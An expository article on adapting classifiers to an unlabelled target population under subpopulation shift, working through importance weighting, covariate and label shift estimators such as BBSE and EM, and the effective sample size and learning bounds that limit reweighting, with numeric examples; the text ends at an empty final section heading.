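# Transferring classifiers under subpopulation shift: importance weighting, exponential tilting and identifiability

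## What does it mean to transfer a classifier to an unlabelled population?

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a label, such as a species or a diagnosis. Developers fit the rule to labelled examples, then apply it to examples whose labels they don't know. The usual guarantees for this procedure require both sets of examples to come from the same population, and in practice they often don't. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model that a company fitted to younger patients in another region. Statisticians and computer scientists study this problem as transfer learning or domain adaptation. In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers have inputs from the new population but no labels. This is common because inputs accumulate without extra work, while each label may take a specialist an hour.

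### The two populations and the notation

The source population P is the one with labelled data, and the target population Q is the one the classifier will be used on. An analyst has pairs (x, y) of inputs and labels from the source, but only inputs x from the target. The label Y is 0 or 1. The input X = (A, Z) consists of a recorded group attribute A, such as a patient's age band or the background of a picture, and everything else, Z. Lowercase p and q denote the densities of P and Q, or probabilities for discrete variables.

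The source posterior, η(x) = P(Y=1 | x), is the probability of label 1 given the input x in the source. Ordinary methods can estimate it with enough labelled source data. They can't estimate the corresponding target probability, Q(Y=1 | x), because the target data have no labels. This probability describes the target relation, which is the distribution of the label given the features in the target. The importance weight, w(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y), measures how common a pair (x,y) is in the target relative to the source.

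An analyst may want a classifier that predicts well in the target population, or a reliable estimate of how well an existing classifier will do there. A hospital needs the estimate even if it cannot change the model. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, illustrate both aims with an image-recognition contest whose training pictures came mostly from North America and Western Europe. A model fitted to those pictures will probably do worse on pictures from Africa and Asia, and its score on held-out Western pictures is a poor guide to how much worse.

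### Subpopulation shift and spurious correlation

The training set in that contest did contain some African and Asian pictures, only too few. This is the typical pattern of subpopulation shift: the same subgroups occur in both populations, in other proportions, and each subgroup stays the same inside. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write it as a pair of mixtures. If D_g is the distribution of inputs and labels within group g, then

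P = Σ α_g D_g and Q = Σ β_g D_g,

with the same D_g in both sums and different shares α_g and β_g. The definition is stricter than it looks. If the target hospital also uses a different scanner, the groups themselves have changed and the mixture formula no longer describes the shift.

The analyst chooses how to define the groups. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* that researchers sometimes define groups by an attribute alone, sometimes by the label alone, and commonly by both when they worry about spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the source but need not hold in the target.

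The standard illustration is a thought experiment about cows and camels from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network is trained on pictures in which most of the cows happen to stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" was enough to keep its training error low. The correlation between animal and background was real in the training pictures. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore a judgement about the data the classifier will be used on next, and we cannot settle it by examining one pooled data set.

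### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built a data set in which they could control such a correlation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They put 95% of each kind on its usual background in the training set, and split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

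| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |

The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds in forests. In this set, the background is a strong predictor of the type of bird. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the probability that a bird is a waterbird as 0.852 on a water background and 0.016 on land. In the test set both probabilities are 0.22, so the background doesn't help predict the type of bird.

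Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures until it classified nearly every training image correctly. On test images it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training data, so a developer who checked the model on more pictures from the source would see roughly 97.3%.

In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images and 22.2% of the test images, so the proportions of the two kinds of bird hardly change between source and target. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) describes these proportions as changing, but nearly all of the change is in which bird appears with which background. A method that corrected only for a change in class proportions would therefore make almost no correction.

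### A four-cell example

A simulation by Cheng and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It has a binary label Y and a binary attribute A, which give four cells. The simulation is abstract, but its numbers fit the cows and camels example well if Y = 1 means cow and A = 0 means grass.

| (Y, A) | Reading | Source share | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | camel on grass | 0.1 | 0.5 |
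| (0, 1) | camel on sand | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | cow on grass | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the source, half of all pictures show grass and 0.4 of all pictures show cows on grass, so P(Y=1 | A=0) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In the target, 0.6 of the pictures show grass and only 0.1 show cows on grass, so Q(Y=1 | A=0) = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. On sand, the probability of a cow rises from P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to Q(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A classifier that used only the background would predict "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand. It would be right 80% of the time in the source but only 20% of the time in the target. Always predicting "camel" would be right 60% of the time in the target.

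Like real classifiers, this one uses more than the background. The remaining features Z include a measurement that depends on the label. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2, centred on 3 for camels and 0 for cows, in both populations and on both backgrounds. The other three coordinates of Z carry no further information about the label once A is known. The best source classifier combines the measurement with the background. On grass, where cows are four times as common as camels in the source, it predicts "cow" for any measurement below about 3.3. With the target's proportions, the right cut-off on grass would be about −0.6. More than half of the camels on grass have measurements between these two cut-offs, and the source classifier mislabels them only because it relies on the source's proportions.

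The densities in the simulation imply that this classifier is right about 85% of the time in the source. Cheng and colleagues applied it unchanged to the target and found an accuracy of 53.5%. A classifier fitted to target labels, which a real analyst would not have, reached 85%. The two populations are therefore equally easy to classify, and the whole loss in accuracy comes from applying the source's proportions to the target.

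### Covariate shift and label shift

Most work on transfer assumes that one part of the joint distribution of X and Y stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the label given the features stays the same, so P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). This is a natural assumption when the features cause the label. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of the features within each class stays the same, so P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). This suits cases where the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

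The four-cell example violates both covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the odds of "cow" at each input would stay the same, but on grass they fall from 4:1 in favour to 5:1 against, a factor of 20, regardless of the measurement in Z. Under label shift, the odds would change by the same factor everywhere, but on sand they rise twelvefold. Label shift would also leave the share of cows standing on grass unchanged, but it falls from 80% in the source to 25% in the target.

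Cheng and colleagues give a realistic medical example with the same structure as the invented one. Let A be demographic features such as age and sex, Y a disease, and Z its symptoms, such as an X-ray image or a blood marker. The disease does not cause a patient's age, and the symptoms do not cause the disease. Some features are therefore upstream of the label and others downstream, so neither the assumption that the features cause the label nor the assumption that the label causes the features fits both groups.

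Suppose a model moves from a city hospital to a rural clinic, where the disease is three times as common among old patients as in the city but no more common among young ones. The covariate shift assumption fails because a 70-year-old with an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to have the disease at the clinic than in the city. The label shift assumption also fails because sick patients are older on average at the clinic, so the distribution of features within the class "sick" has changed. Patients of the same age and disease status might still show the same range of symptoms in both places. Cheng and colleagues build their method on this weaker assumption, which they call group-label shift.

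### Why the inputs alone do not settle the labels

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an analyst has unlimited data and so knows the source distribution of (X, Y) and the target distribution of X exactly. For any function r(x) with values between 0 and 1, the analyst could suppose that a target input x has label 1 with probability r(x). This gives a valid joint distribution, with q(x,1) = r(x)q(x) and q(x,0) = (1 − r(x))q(x), that matches the observed distribution of inputs exactly. The target pictures could be all cows, all camels, or any mix of the two. The source labels can't narrow this down without an assumption about how the source and target joint distributions are related.

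*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a pair of cases that shows the consequences of this. In one version, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must be a single cut-off, with label 1 below it and label 0 above. When it is fitted to the unweighted source, the best cut-off is 0.7, which assigns label 0 to the entire target. When the source examples are reweighted to match the target inputs, the best cut-off is 1, which assigns label 1 to the entire target. If the target labels follow the source rule, the reweighted classifier gets every target example right and the unweighted one gets every example wrong. The reverse is true if the target labels are all 0, and the analyst has the same data in both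 cases.

Covariate shift rules out the second of these cases, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that it is not a sufficient assumption by itself. For example, closely spaced points on a line could be divided so that the source contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered ones, labelled either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds either way, since no point occurs in both populations and so no point can have conflicting labels. The target error rates of any classifier a method returns add up to 1 across the two possibilities, so under one of them it errs at least half the time. The example works because the populations lack overlap, the condition that whatever occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Giving the target points a tiny probability in the source would formally restore overlap, but a source sample of ordinary size would still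 contain none of them.

A quantity is identifiable under given assumptions when the source distribution of (X, Y) and the target distribution of X determine it uniquely. Under covariate shift with overlap, for example, the target relation is identifiable because it equals η(x). More data reduces the error in estimating an identifiable quantity, but it cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

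An assumption can identify the target quantity and still be false. Suppose an analyst of the four-cell example records only the background, A, and wants the share of cows in the target, which is actually 0.4. Grass appears in 60% of the target pictures. Under covariate shift, the share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Under label shift, the share π must satisfy 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.6, so π = 2/3. Both answers are wrong, and the analyst can't detect this from A alone. Recording the measurement in Z as well would reveal the error under label shift. That measurement averages 3 for camels, 0 for cows and 1.8 in the target, so label shift would require a cow share of 0.4, which contradicts the 2/3 obtained from the backgrounds.

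## How does reweighting source data imitate the target?

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 source pictures from the four-cell example. About 100 of them show camels on grass, whereas a target sample of the same size would have about 500. Counting each of the 100 pictures five times gives camels on grass the influence they would have in the target. Importance weighting makes this correction for every kind of example. Most of the work is finding the weights without target labels, since applying them takes only simple arithmetic.

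### The weighting identity

Let h(x,y) be any quantity that depends on an input and its label. It could be a classifier's loss, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The average of h in the target is

E_Q[h(X,Y)] = Σ_y ∫ h(x,y) q(x,y) dx.

Multiplying and dividing by p(x,y) inside the integral leaves its value unchanged:

E_Q[h(X,Y)] = Σ_y ∫ h(x,y) · [q(x,y)/p(x,y)] · p(x,y) dx = E_P[w(X,Y) h(X,Y)].

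The right-hand side is an average over the source, where the analyst has labels. With n source examples, the analyst can estimate it by (1/n) Σ w(x_i,y_i) h(x_i,y_i). When h is the loss of an existing classifier, this sum estimates the classifier's loss in the target. To fit a new classifier for the target, the analyst minimizes the weighted loss.

The division only makes sense if there is overlap, meaning that every combination of x and y that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, writes this condition as q(x,y) > 0 ⇒ p(x,y) > 0. If the source had no cows on sand, there would be no such pictures to reweight, so the weighted average would leave out 30% of the target, and the weights would average 0.7 in the source instead of 1.

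In the four-cell simulation, Z has the same distribution in both populations given A and Y, so its density cancels and the weight depends only on the cell. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for camels on grass, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for camels on sand, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for cows on grass and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for cows on sand. Multiplying the source shares by these weights gives the target shares of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A rule that predicts "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand misclassifies camels on grass and cows on sand, so its error rate in the source is 20%. Weighting those errors gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8, which is the rule's error rate in the target.

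These weights came from the target shares of all four cells, and an analyst without target labels doesn't have those. There are two ways to split the weight into parts:

w(x,y) = [q(x)/p(x)] · [Q(y|x)/P(y|x)] = [q(y)/p(y)] · [q(x|y)/p(x|y)].

Under covariate shift, Q(y|x)/P(y|x) equals 1, so w = q(x)/p(x). Under label shift, q(x|y)/p(x|y) equals 1, so w = q(y)/p(y). Either assumption removes the part of the weight that the analyst cannot estimate.

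### Covariate shift: comparing the inputs

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000 and proposed weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), the target density of the inputs divided by their source density. Neither density involves labels, so the analyst could estimate each one from inputs alone and divide. This works badly when there are many features, because density estimation is then hard, and where p(x) is small, a small error in it becomes a large error in the ratio.

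A classifier can estimate the ratio directly. Pool n_P source inputs with n_Q target inputs, and train a classifier to tell which population each input came from. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x in the pool came from the target are

Pr(target | x) / Pr(source | x) = n_Q q(x) / (n_P p(x)).

Rearranging gives

q(x)/p(x) = (n_P/n_Q) · Pr(target | x) / Pr(source | x).

In the four-cell example, suppose the analyst pools 1,000 source pictures with 2,000 target pictures and records only the background. Grass appears in 500 source pictures and 1,200 target pictures, so the odds that a grass picture came from the target are 2.4. Multiplying by the ratio of source to target sample sizes, 1,000/2,000, gives a weight of 1.2. Sand appears in 500 source pictures and 800 target pictures, which gives a weight of 0.8. If a classifier could separate source pictures from target pictures perfectly,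 the odds would all be zero or infinite, because the two populations would not overlap.

Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed kernel mean matching, which needs no such classifier. It chooses one weight for each source input so that the weighted source inputs and the target inputs have nearly the same averages over a large family of functions. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, point out that because this method gives weights only at the source inputs, there is no straightforward way to tune its settings on held-out data. Their alternative, KLIEP, models w(x) as a sum of bell curves with non-negative coefficients. It maximizes the average of log w(x) over the target inputs while keeping the average of w(x) over the source inputs at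 1. The fitted function gives a weight for any input, so the analyst can choose the width of the bell curves by checking the fit on held-out target inputs.

Sugiyama and colleagues compared these methods on nine benchmark data sets with 100 labelled source examples each. KLIEP weights reduced the average test error by 6% relative to no weighting. Weights from separately estimated densities increased it by 7%, and weights from a logistic source-versus-target classifier increased it by 6%. Kernel mean matching ranged from 2% better to 20% worse, depending on a setting the analyst must choose. With samples this small, weighting can easily increase the error.

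In the later paper *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer estimate the weights and train the final classifier in a single optimisation, without modelling either density. In *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) show that the existing methods are special cases of one procedure, which fits a model of the density ratio to the true ratio. The methods differ in how they measure the mismatch.

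Under covariate shift, the best prediction at each input is the same in both populations. A model flexible enough to represent η(x) will therefore approach it with or without weights, given overlap and enough data. Weights matter when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, like the single cut-off in Ben-David and colleagues' example.

### Label shift: inverting the confusion matrix

Under label shift, each class has a single weight. With two classes, the only unknown is the share of label 1 in the target.

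Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes and was trained on data from when pneumonia was rare. Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), estimates the true rate from the classifier's predictions.

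Write ŷ for the classifier's prediction. It depends only on the input, so under label shift the classifier flags the same fraction of sick patients in both populations, and the same fraction of healthy ones. It follows that

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ,y) w(y).

The analyst can measure p(ŷ,y), the confusion matrix, on held-out source examples. Running the classifier on the target inputs gives q(ŷ). This leaves one equation and one unknown weight for each class.

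Suppose 20% of source patients are sick, and the classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. In the target it flags 45% of patients. The equations for flagged and unflagged patients are

0.16 w(1) + 0.08 w(0) = 0.45

0.04 w(1) + 0.72 w(0) = 0.55.

The determinant of the matrix is 0.16 × 0.72 − 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.112. Inverting the matrix gives

w(1) = (0.72 × 0.45 − 0.08 × 0.55)/0.112 = 2.5

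w(0) = (0.16 × 0.55 − 0.04 × 0.45)/0.112 = 0.625.

The target share of sick patients is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, although the classifier flags only 45%. For two classes, a shortcut that Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021) call the adjusted count in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* gives the same result. It subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which gives (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used such an estimator in 1966. They added proofs of error bounds and showed that the method works with modern classifiers on images.

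BBSE works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. If the classifier flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate, the flagged share would be the same at any prevalence, and estimating the prevalence would require dividing by zero. If a weak classifier flags 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the divisor is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence.

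Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, state the general condition that the classes' feature distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Two classes satisfy this if their distributions differ, but three may not. Suppose that patients with disease C have the same feature distribution as an even mixture of patients with diseases A and B. Replacing 100 patients who have C with 50 who have A and 50 who have B would then leave the overall feature distribution unchanged, so no method could estimate how common C is.

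Sampling error matters even when the condition holds. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with RLLS, a regularised version of BBSE. It penalises weights for departing from 1, which means no shift, so a small sample is less likely to produce extreme weights.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, instead compute a range for each weight. They put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of each weight consistent with these intervals. In the hospital example, if the analyst knows each of the six numbers only to within 0.02, the weight for sick patients could be anywhere from about 1.97 to 3.16. Li and colleagues also tested single estimated weights, which ignore this uncertainty. With 100 source and 100 target examples, they used these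 weights to build sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, and the sets fell well short of that.

### Label shift: expectation-maximisation

BBSE, in its basic form, treats a patient with a score of 0.51 the same as a patient with a score of 0.99, since it flags both. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed a method in 2002 that uses the scores themselves. It is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for estimation with missing data, and here the missing data are the target labels. The analyst starts with a guess π(y) for the target class proportions, usually the source proportions, and repeats two steps:

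1. For each target input x, update the class probabilities to match the current guess: P_π(y|x) = [π(y)/p(y)] P(y|x) / Σ_j [π(j)/p(j)] P(j|x).
2. Average these probabilities over all target inputs, and use the result as the new π(y).

In the hospital example, suppose the classifier gives only two scores. In the source data, 0.16/0.24 = 67% of flagged patients are sick, and 0.04/0.76 = 5% of unflagged ones. Starting from the source prevalence of 0.20, the estimates of the target prevalence are 0.33, 0.41 and 0.46 after one, two and three rounds, and they converge to 0.50, the same answer as BBSE. As Garg and colleagues note, the procedure maximises a concave likelihood, so it can't get stuck at a merely local maximum.

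The calculation treats the classifier's scores as true source probabilities, so the scores must be calibrated: among source inputs with a score of 0.8, 80% should have the label. Neural networks are often overconfident, with scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the classifier in the hospital example gives every flagged patient a score of 100% and every other patient 0%. Step 1 can't change a probability of 0 or 1, so EM would return the raw count, 45%. BBSE would still return 50%, because it learns the error rates from labelled source data. Garg and colleagues proved that, under label shift, EM converges to the true weights if the scores are calibrated and the linear independence condition holds. For a calibrated classifier, that condition holds exactly when the confusion matrix based on the scores is invertible, so EM and BBSE fail in the same cases.

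The standard remedy is to recalibrate the scores on held-out source data. In 2020, Alexandari and colleagues introduced bias-corrected temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores by a common factor to reduce overconfidence and adds a separate adjustment for each class. The class adjustments matter because an error that favours one class directly distorts the estimated proportions. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) showed this by adding a constant to the log-odds of every prediction. Several estimators became less accurate as the constant grew.

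The source proportions p(y) in step 1 also have to be consistent with the scores. This is a problem for a model that was never fitted to labelled examples of the task, because it has no source proportions in the usual sense. For such a model, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) concludes that the analyst must divide by the proportions implicit in the model's own probabilities.

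### How the label-shift methods compare

An experiment by Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, shows the value of calibration. They drastically changed the class proportions in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled examples for calibration.

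| Method | Raw scores | After bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| RLLS | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 2.1 |

Zhang and colleagues propose a new method, LEIP, which accepts the classifier's most confident predictions first, then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating the class proportions after each one. EM's lead over RLLS depends on the amount of data as well as on calibration. With 4,000 calibration examples, the two were tied at 2.8.

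Garg and colleagues investigated why EM outperforms BBSE. When they calibrated the classifier using only its confusion matrix, EM performed about as well as BBSE. They concluded that EM does better because it uses detail in the classifier's scores that BBSE discards.

In the most recent broad comparison, *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) ranked six methods on 42 data sets of text, tables and images, with 1 as the best possible rank. BBSE had an average rank of 4.1 and EM 2.5. Two methods that model the full distribution of scores in each class did slightly better than EM, at 2.2 and 1.9, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. The plain average of the source probabilities over the target inputs came last, at 5.7. This average is the correct estimate under covariate shift, but the researchers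 had created label shift.

Schumacher and colleagues tested 24 methods on 40 data sets and found that none was best overall. EM was among the leaders when there were many classes. With two classes, one of the best was a refinement of the adjusted count that repeats the calculation at many decision thresholds and takes the median. EM or a density-based method is therefore a reasonable first choice when the analyst has enough labelled source data to calibrate the classifier well. BBSE and RLLS are safer when calibration is poor, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason these two methods remain the most widely used.

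These rankings apply only under label shift. The Zhang and Moreo teams both created their target samples by resampling whole examples class by class, which guarantees label shift.

### Both assumptions on the four-cell example

Suppose the analyst of the four-cell example records only the background, A. Under covariate shift, the weights are 1.2 on grass and 0.8 on sand. Tasche describes two ways to obtain the target prevalence. The first averages the source probabilities over the target inputs, which gave 0.56 earlier. The second adds up the weighted source examples with label 1, which gives 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56. Tasche suggests using one to check the other. Here they agree, although the true prevalence is 0.4. The check can reveal errors in estimating the weights or the probabilities, but it can't reveal that covariate shift is false, because the two formulas are equal under that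 assumption.

Assuming label shift gives a worse estimate of the target's cow prevalence, 2/3. BBSE reaches it by solving the same equation as before, with the background as its "prediction". EM starts at the source prevalence of 0.5, reaches the covariate-shift answer of 0.56 after one round, and then continues to 2/3. Both the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions therefore imply that cows became more common in the target, when they actually became rarer.

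Label-shift weighting would not make the source match the target even if we knew the true class proportions. The weights would then be 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for camels and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for cows. The table shows each cell's share after each kind of weighting.

| Cell | Source | Covariate-shift weights | Label-shift weights, estimated | Label-shift weights, true class proportions | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
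| Camel on grass | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Camel on sand | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Cow on grass | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Cow on sand | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

In all three weighted versions, most cows still stand on grass and most camels on sand. The rule that predicts the animal from the background therefore appears 80% accurate in each, as it does in the source, but it is only 20% accurate in the target. More data would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data.

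Weights that depend only on the background or only on the animal preserve the association between the two. In the source, the odds of a cow are 4:1 on grass and 1:4 on sand, a ratio of 16. Background weights leave both odds unchanged, and animal weights multiply both by the same number, so the ratio stays at 16 even if the analyst multiplies the two kinds of weight together. In the target, the odds are 1:5 on grass and 3:1 on sand, a ratio of 1/15.

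The covariate-shift weights and the estimated label-shift weights both reproduce the observed 60% of grass pictures exactly, so checking the backgrounds does not reveal the mistake. Tasche notes that, in general, such data cannot establish which assumption is true. Additional features such as the measurement in Z can contradict label shift, but with overlap they cannot contradict covariate shift, because any distribution of target inputs is compatible with an unchanged η(x).

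*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes a similar shift outside simulations, at a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, the share of customers who leave has risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state leavers look the same as before, and so do stayers. A single weight for all leavers can't raise the departure rate in some states and lower it in others, and a single weight for each state doesn't change the departure rate within it. The company needs a weight for each combination of state and outcome, like the weights of 5, 0.25, 0.25 and 3 for the combinations of background and animal.

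## Why can importance weights be unstable?

Even if an analyst knows the exact weight for every combination of background and animal, the weighted source average equals the target average only when averaged over many repeated samples. In a single sample, a few heavily weighted pictures can dominate the result. In practice the analyst also has to estimate the weights, which adds error. And a large neural network can fit every training example whatever its weight, so the weights may have no effect. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

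### Effective sample size

Let h again be a quantity such as a classifier's loss, and suppose for simplicity that it has the same mean and the same variance σ² in every group. The weighted average of n source examples, Σ w_i h_i / Σ w_i, then has variance

σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)².

An ordinary average of m examples has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

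This number is the effective sample size. Importance weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample Σ w_i is close to n and Σ w_i² is close to n E_P[w²]. This gives

n_eff ≈ n / E_P[w²].

Because the weights average 1, E_P[w²] equals 1 plus their variance. Any variation in the weights therefore costs precision.

In the four-cell example, E_P[w²] = 0.1 × 5² + 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 3² = 3.45. A sample of 500 source pictures therefore has an effective sample size of about 145. Camels on grass contribute 2.5 of the 3.45, although they make up a tenth of the source.

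The loss is larger in Waterbirds. Suppose an analyst reweights its 4,795 training images so that all four groups count equally. Each group's weight is 0.25 divided by its share, which is 21.4 for waterbirds on land and 0.34 for landbirds on land. With four equal groups the formula becomes

n_eff = 16 / (1/3,498 + 1/184 + 1/56 + 1/1,057) ≈ 652.

The 56 pictures of waterbirds on land account for 73% of the sum in the denominator of the effective sample size. Adding 56 more of these pictures would raise the effective sample size to about 1,026. Adding 3,498 more pictures of landbirds on land would raise it only to about 656.

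The loss of effective sample size also compounds across features. If the features are independent, the weight is a product with one factor per feature, and so is E_P[w²]. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ, E_P[w²] = exp(μ²). A shift of 0.133 standard deviations in one feature gives 1.02, which reduces the effective sample size by about 2%. The same shift in 512 features gives more than 8,000, so 1,000 source examples would have an effective sample size below one, even with exact weights.

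### Learning bounds

In 2010, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that E_P[w²] also controls how well weighted data can guide learning. Write R(f) for the target error rate of a classifier f, and R_w(f) for its weighted estimate from n source examples. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R_w(f) + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ)/n).

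They state this bound for weights that depend only on the input, but the same proof works for w(x,y). In the four-cell example, M = 5. With 500 source pictures and δ = 0.05, the true error rate could exceed the estimate by up to 0.22. With 500 labelled target pictures, that margin would be 0.11. If the analyst picks the best of N classifiers, the margin grows because log N + log(1/δ) replaces log(1/δ).

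The maximum weight M appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, so one large weight does little harm if it is rare enough to leave E_P[w²] small. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on E_P[w²] is unavoidable. If the candidate classifiers include one that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed probability the estimate for some candidate is off by √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more.

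Many realistic weights have no maximum. For example, the ratio of the densities of two normal distributions with equal standard deviations and different means grows without limit in one direction. If E_P[w²] is finite, there is still an error bound, but it shrinks roughly like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4. For normal distributions, E_P[w²] is finite when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

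Below that ratio, E_P[w²] is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose both populations centre on 0, with standard deviation 1 in the source and 10 in the target. Nearly three quarters of the target lies more than 3.5 from the centre, where a source sample of 1,000 usually has no points. Any point that does appear there gets at least about 430 times the weight of a point at the centre. The effective sample size computed from the observed weights can therefore look adequate only because the sample contains none of the points that would sharply reduce it.

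In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues with two-dimensional inputs and exact weights, the weighted classifier improved quickly with more data when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the classifier's error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

### Errors in estimated weights

Estimation error makes the weights even less stable where the source and target overlap little. When the two samples are of equal size, the source-versus-target classifier gives each input a weight equal to its estimated odds of coming from the target. An input with a target probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and an error of 0.005 in the probability changes that weight by only about 2%. At a probability of 0.99 the weight is 99, and the same error would change it to about 66 or 199. Such inputs also have the fewest source examples nearby,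 so the analyst has little data for estimating the probability accurately.

With many features, the classifier can produce useless weights. Suppose an analyst pools 1,000 source and 1,000 target inputs that have more than 2,000 features each. A linear classifier can separate almost any such pool perfectly, even if both samples come from the same population. The estimated odds would then be zero for every source example. Regularisation prevents this by penalising extreme fits, but the weights then depend on the penalty strength the analyst chose.

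More labelled source data doesn't remove this kind of error. If the analyst uses estimated weights u instead of w, the estimated loss is off by E_P[(w − u)h] on average, regardless of the sample size. In the four-cell example, a weight of 6 instead of 5 for camels on grass would put the error rate of the background rule at 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 90% instead of 80%. This is one reason to use the group structure of a subpopulation shift when it exists, because four numbers are far easier to estimate than a function of thousands of features.

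### Why large networks can ignore the weights

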